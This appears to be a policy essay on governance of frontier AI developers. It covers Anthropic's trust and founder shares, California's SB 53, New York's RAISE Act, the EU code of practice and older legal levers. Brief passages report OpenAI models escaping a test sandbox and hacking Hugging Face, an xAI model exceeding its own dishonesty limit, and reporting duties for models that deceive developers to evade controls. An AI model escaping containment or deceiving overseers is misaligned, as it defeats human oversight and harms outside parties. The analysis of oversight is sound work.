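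Daniela Amodei, a founder and top executive of Anthropic, sits on its nominating committee, according to a Reuters article that KSL reprinted as *Who controls powerful AI?* The committee may challenge the trust's choice of directors. Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to have an independent nominating committee, but it exempts "controlled companies". Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls a majority of its board, so the trust's own power legally allows Amodei to serve on the committee.

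OpenAI's employees had no vote on the board's firing of Sam Altman in 2023, but they settled the dispute by threatening to quit. Anthropic's decision to give its employees a formal say may be safer. The trustees can find out in advance whether they have enough support, and a vote against the founders could give the trust an authority that OpenAI's board never had. Employees who lose a vote also have less excuse for walking out than employees nobody consulted.

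It is less clear that employees would vote for caution. Many own stock, which gives them a financial temptation that the trustees were chosen not to have. But many also joined because they worry about AI, and a good number signed the July statement on slowing the frontier. A founder they like could probably sway them either way. According to Rijo, employees who leave for a rival lose their voting stock, which at least keeps competitors' staff out of the vote.

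Founder control can end in two ways. The Class F share lapses if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their joint company for 90 days. According to Ifeng, the founders can also give it up ten years after the company went public. The board would then divide into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover.

The trust would continue after that. TechCrunch reported that it would end only if 85 percent of common shareholders voted to end it, or if the trust itself withdrew with the board's approval. Holders of a little more than 15 percent could therefore block a shareholder vote to end it, and a company that merely found the trust inconvenient would find it very hard to reach the threshold. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone.

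The designers included such a vote from the start because they didn't want an untested structure to become permanent. Morley and colleagues describe several ways to amend it. The trustees and the stockholders can change it by agreement, as could the trustees and the directors until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change it without the trustees' consent, and the required majority grows over time. This is a sensible way to avoid too rigid a rule, and it makes changes easiest in the early years, when the stakes are lowest. It also gives investors some protection against trustees who misuse their power.

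### Whether the trustees have changed anything

Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Claude Mythos Preview looks like the kind the trust was meant to encourage. The model was particularly good at hacking, and the company offered it only through a limited programme. In the prospectus, Anthropic cites this as evidence that it restricts or delays new abilities for safety reasons, and adds that it has chosen not to build image and video generators, though they would be commercially attractive. But in the passages Reuters reported, the company credits itself and doesn't mention the trustees.

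The trustees could have influenced the decision without anyone announcing it. They can advise the executives privately, and executives who know that the trust elects most of the board may avoid decisions the trustees would dislike. A governing body that seldom uses its powers could therefore be either effective or useless, because an effective one might seldom need to use them. Anthropic also had an obvious motive for the restriction apart from the trust, since a hacking tool in the wrong hands could have done enormous damage to its reputation.

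Two of the trust's directors, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. The trust probably has the most influence here, because directors on such a committee can question the people who test the models. But the two directors are accountable to the company as well as to the trust, and nobody has shown that they delayed or altered a release.

Secrecy has made all this harder to judge. On October 22, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, criticized the trust for operating under undisclosed terms. Two weeks earlier, loops had asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, arguing that the public has an interest in knowing who governs such powerful models. Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements as exhibits to its prospectus on October 26, three years after it began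 citing the trust as a safeguard. Outsiders can now check what powers the trustees have. To learn how the trustees use them, outsiders would need more information, such as a yearly report from the trustees on what they asked for and whether they got it.

Critics also doubt that the trustees know enough about the danger they are meant to guard against. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. In October it had four members and one empty seat. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and is the only one of the first five trustees still serving. The other three are Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

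These trustees are well qualified. Bernanke made unpopular decisions under political pressure at the Federal Reserve, and someone with an established reputation elsewhere has less to fear from a quarrel with Anthropic. But none of the four built a career in AI safety research, though they can hire or consult experts. When executives say a worrying test result is less serious than it looks, a trustee needs the technical knowledge to challenge them or an adviser who doesn't work for them. Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, had that knowledge when he was one of the first trustees. He now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

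## Whether law can hold a developer to its own policy

Since January 1, 2026, California has been able to fine large AI developers for breaking their own safety policies. The law that allows this, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), doesn't set a standard for how safe a model has to be. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely.

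### How a policy becomes a duty

*California SB 53* (2025, text from AGORA, an online collection of AI laws) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means the risk that a single incident involving a model kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets capability thresholds and what it does when a model crosses one.

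The developer decides what its framework says about each subject, but failing to follow the framework is a violation, and the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. If the developer materially changes the framework, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) explains why California left so much to developers. Legislators risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 therefore relies on developers to design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose evidence about the risks, and gives officials some means of checking that evidence.

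Liability under the Act mostly doesn't depend on whether a company was weak-willed or insincere. A developer that breaks a framework still in force is liable either way. False statements about compliance are a separate violation, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that changes its framework only has to give its reasons, which don't have to convince anyone. The Act contains no exception for pressure from rivals, but a developer can write one into its framework.

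The 30 days seem to run from the change, so the public could learn of a weaker rule a month after the company adopts it. Anthropic's scaling policy is slightly stricter because it requires the company to publish a revision by the day it takes effect.

### New York and Europe

New York copied most of California's law in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The European Union's AI Act instead requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable models, and a code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to do that.

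| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they publish | The framework, and a report with each new model | The same, with a more detailed framework | Summaries, where the public needs them; the full documents go to the EU's AI Office |
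| Who can amend the framework | The developer, with a published justification within 30 days | The same | The developer, which must send the AI Office the new version within five business days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | No protection of its own | A promise not to retaliate, plus the EU's general whistleblower law |
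| December 2026 | In force | In force from January 1, 2027 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 under the AI Act's timetable |

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law, requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. It also lets a new state office add reporting and publication requirements, so New York can tighten some of its rules without passing another law. The law firm Davis Polk notes that developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

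The new office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). It opened registration for developers on November 10 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

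Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July and effective in 2027, that requires developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, says no other US jurisdiction requires this.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* concludes that the EU's rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any US state law. The EU's code of practice also contains something close to an if-then commitment. A signatory must define in advance which risks it will accept, and may continue developing or selling a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The company still makes that judgement, but the AI Office receives its reasoning and can challenge it. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it meets the AI Act's requirements. A European developer therefore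 can't avoid its duties by writing an undemanding framework.

### Employees who report a breach

A state can enforce a framework only if it finds out what the company did, and employees are often the first to know. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also let these staff report anonymously inside the company, and must pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter, so that directors don't have to rely on the chief executive to hear about problems.

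Late amendments removed contractors from the Act's special protection for whistleblowers and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes the changes for narrowing who qualifies. An engineer who works on something else but notices a breach doesn't get this special protection.

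"Illusion" seems too strong, however, because SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for other employees. That law protects people who report illegal conduct, which now includes a developer's violation of its own published framework. Before 2026, an engineer who complained that her company had ignored its scaling policy was usually not reporting anything illegal.

### Anthropic's two documents

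When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said the bill would formalize what Anthropic and many other developers already did, and gave its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. But shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it.

Anthropic describes the new framework as largely an evolution of its existing practices. The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and sabotage or loss of control by AI. It also sets out how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company has two documents because it wants the policy to concentrate on its "most central measures" against the catastrophic risks it prioritizes, and will deal with differing legal requirements "through separate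 documents". This separation may partly explain why Anthropic could drop cyberattacks and nuclear weapons from the scaling policy in February 2026 without comment.

Keeping the documents separate is reasonable, because a policy that had to satisfy several governments would become long and hard to follow. But the separation also affects which promises a state can enforce. If only the compliance framework counts under SB 53, California can't fine Anthropic merely for breaking its scaling policy. Anthropic's promise to delay a model when the company has a clear lead, for instance, would be enforceable only if the compliance framework repeated it.

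The attorney general could argue that the scaling policy also counts as a framework under SB 53. The Act defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the policy fits that definition fairly well. Anthropic could answer that the Act requires one framework and that it has made clear which document that is, so a court would have to decide.

Even if Anthropic won that argument, SB 53 would still prohibit it from making materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, including statements about the scaling policy. For example, Anthropic has promised to show each unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 people. If it showed one to only 20 and claimed to have kept the promise, it might break the law, but it probably wouldn't if it admitted the shortfall.

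SB 53 would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. Even if the scaling policy had been the framework the law requires, the company could have removed the promise by publishing a new version and a justification, both of which it published anyway.

### The first alleged breach

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that critics say its Preparedness Framework required. The Midas Project said the release violated both the framework and the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

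OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It said indirect tests and its experts' judgement indicated that the model lacked the long-range autonomy that, on its reading, would have made the safeguards necessary. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. In its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI also advertises the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". This makes OpenAI's defence harder to accept, though it isn't quite an admission, since a model can work for hours while a person supervises it.

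Under SB 53, OpenAI's claim that the framework's wording was ambiguous would help more against a charge of misleading the public than against a charge of breaking the framework, because the law's good-faith exception applies only to statements. To defeat the charge of breaking the framework, OpenAI would have to persuade a court that its reading was correct, or at least that the text didn't clearly require the safeguards.

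Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, complained that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. OpenAI could easily have amended the rule and published a justification, which would have left the Midas Project with a much weaker case. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

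California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public action seems to have followed in the ten months since. He may have accepted OpenAI's reading, or decided that a case worth so little wasn't a priority. The Midas Project can't bring the case, because only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

### A reason to promise less

A $1 million fine is tiny for these companies. At the rate it generated cash in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would cover the fine in a little over an hour. The publicity and any lawsuits that followed would probably cost much more.

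The law also gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. If xAI again released a model that exceeded the company's own limit on lying, as it did with Grok Code Fast 1 in 2025, it could now face a fine. The risk would be much lower if xAI promised only to "consider appropriate measures" against dishonesty, because hardly anything would break that promise.

Larger fines would make this problem worse. They would deter more breaches, but developers would also make fewer precise promises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a precise promise brings a developer $2 million in goodwill, and that it sees a 10 percent chance of having to break it. A fine of $1 million adds an expected cost of only $100,000, so the developer still makes the promise. With a fine of $50 million, the expected cost is $5 million, so it publishes something vague instead.

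There isn't yet good evidence that SB 53 has had this effect. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after the law came into force, but Karnofsky had been pressing for the change since before the legislature passed it. OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, also before the law passed. The incentive also has a benefit, because if precise promises carry a legal risk, a developer that still makes one gives outsiders better evidence that it means to keep it.

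Legislators can also set a minimum for what a developer must promise. SB 53 does this weakly, by listing subjects the framework must cover. New York's demand for detail and Illinois's audits may do more, though an audit will find few violations if the company's framework commits it to little. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair argument against writing today's tests into a statute, but it is less persuasive against requiring developers to set some definite threshold of their own and give notice before changing it.

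In 2025, xAI missed its own deadline for a full framework by months and suffered little for it. SB 53 sets a low minimum, but under it a large developer that has no framework is now breaking the law.

### The hack that fell outside the law

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to tell the state that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. Most incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. A late amendment restricted some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

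The law's exception for safety evaluations is narrower than suggested by KQED, which says it covers evaluations like OpenAI's. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, except in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company. Even so, it probably had no duty to report, because finding a software flaw and escaping through it may not count as deception.

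Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still thought it was strong. By September he was calling its failure to cover the hack a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

In August, OpenAI asked California for stricter rules, although it had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing, and to strengthen their cybersecurity. OpenAI had just adopted such measures, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

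Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the proposal could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't easily afford the same precautions, though he thought the precautions might be necessary anyway. Seip's remark that people in politics only ever try to bind others fits the proposal quite well, since OpenAI was already bearing the cost of the precautions. But a legal duty would also stop OpenAI from quietly dropping the monitoring once people forgot about Hugging Face.

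### Misleading investors and customers

Older laws can also penalize a company for what it says about safety. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so the Securities Act of 1933 applies to its prospectus. Buyers can sue over a materially false statement or omission there without proving that the company meant to mislead them. To sue over later statements, they generally have to prove that the company misled investors knowingly or recklessly and that this caused their loss.

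The last requirement makes it harder to enforce safety promises through securities law, because a developer that breaks a promise to sell a profitable model may make its shareholders richer, at least until something goes wrong. Vague statements are also hard to sue over. Investors in Goldman Sachs spent 13 years arguing that the bank had misled them with lines such as "our clients' interests always come first". In 2023, an appeals court ruled that they couldn't proceed as a class, because such generic statements hadn't been shown to affect the share price. A developer can also protect itself by warning investors that it may not always put safety first, so securities law gives it more reason to be candid than to keep its promises.

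The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive consumers, though consumers can't sue under its statute themselves. It has long treated breaking a privacy policy as deception. Facebook settled such a case in 2011 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order. Much as under SB 53, the company writes the policy and the government punishes violations. But the commission would have to show that a safety promise mattered to customers, and few people choose a chatbot because its developer might pause development.

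California's consumer law once let anyone sue. In 1998, the activist Marc Kasky used it to sue Nike over its public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories, and the state's supreme court let the case continue. In 2004, voters restricted such lawsuits to people who had lost money or property.

A researcher who took a job because of a developer's promise to pause might instead sue for fraud. But a promise is generally fraudulent only if the developer didn't intend to keep it at the time, so a developer that meant its promise and broke it through weakness of will has a defence.

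### Who can sue over a public purpose

The public can't sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both incorporated, only shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the shares can bring such a suit. If the company is listed, they need 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

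Going public therefore made Anthropic much easier to sue. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, the plaintiffs would need shares worth $10 billion. A few early Anthropic employees with ordinary shares could probably meet the $2 million threshold for a listed company between them.

The plaintiffs would still probably lose. A director satisfies the duty if the decision was informed and disinterested, and if a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve it. A board that read the safety reports, discussed them and released the model anyway would nearly always meet that standard. The plaintiffs would also have to rely on the broad purpose in the charter, because a scaling policy isn't part of the charter.

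OpenAI's nonprofit foundation owns 26 percent of the commercial company, so it could sue as a shareholder, but removing the directors would be quicker. State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf and can act against the foundation if it neglects its mission. California's attorney general used this authority to negotiate the terms of OpenAI's restructuring, so this authority has been the most useful of the older legal powers so far.

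### Federal pressure

The US government can also restrain a developer that has promised nothing. After Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, the White House considered requiring a review of the most capable models before release. According to CSIS, the order the White House issued in June created only a voluntary framework, under which companies can give the government early access. A federal testing centre also had agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

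On June 12, the government used export controls to block people who weren't US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Lawfare reported in October that Anthropic had to withdraw both models until July 1. No state law on developers' frameworks has stopped a release so abruptly. But the government didn't have to show that Anthropic had broken a promise, so this power does little to make a company keep one. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had used its own powers to punish Anthropic for refusing to drop two of its stated limits.

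Federal policy could also weaken the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws, and his administration wants Congress to override them. SB 53 already doesn't apply where it conflicts with federal law, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A developer could therefore promise in its framework never to allow some dangerous use, then sign a Pentagon contract that requires that use, and California could not enforce the promise.
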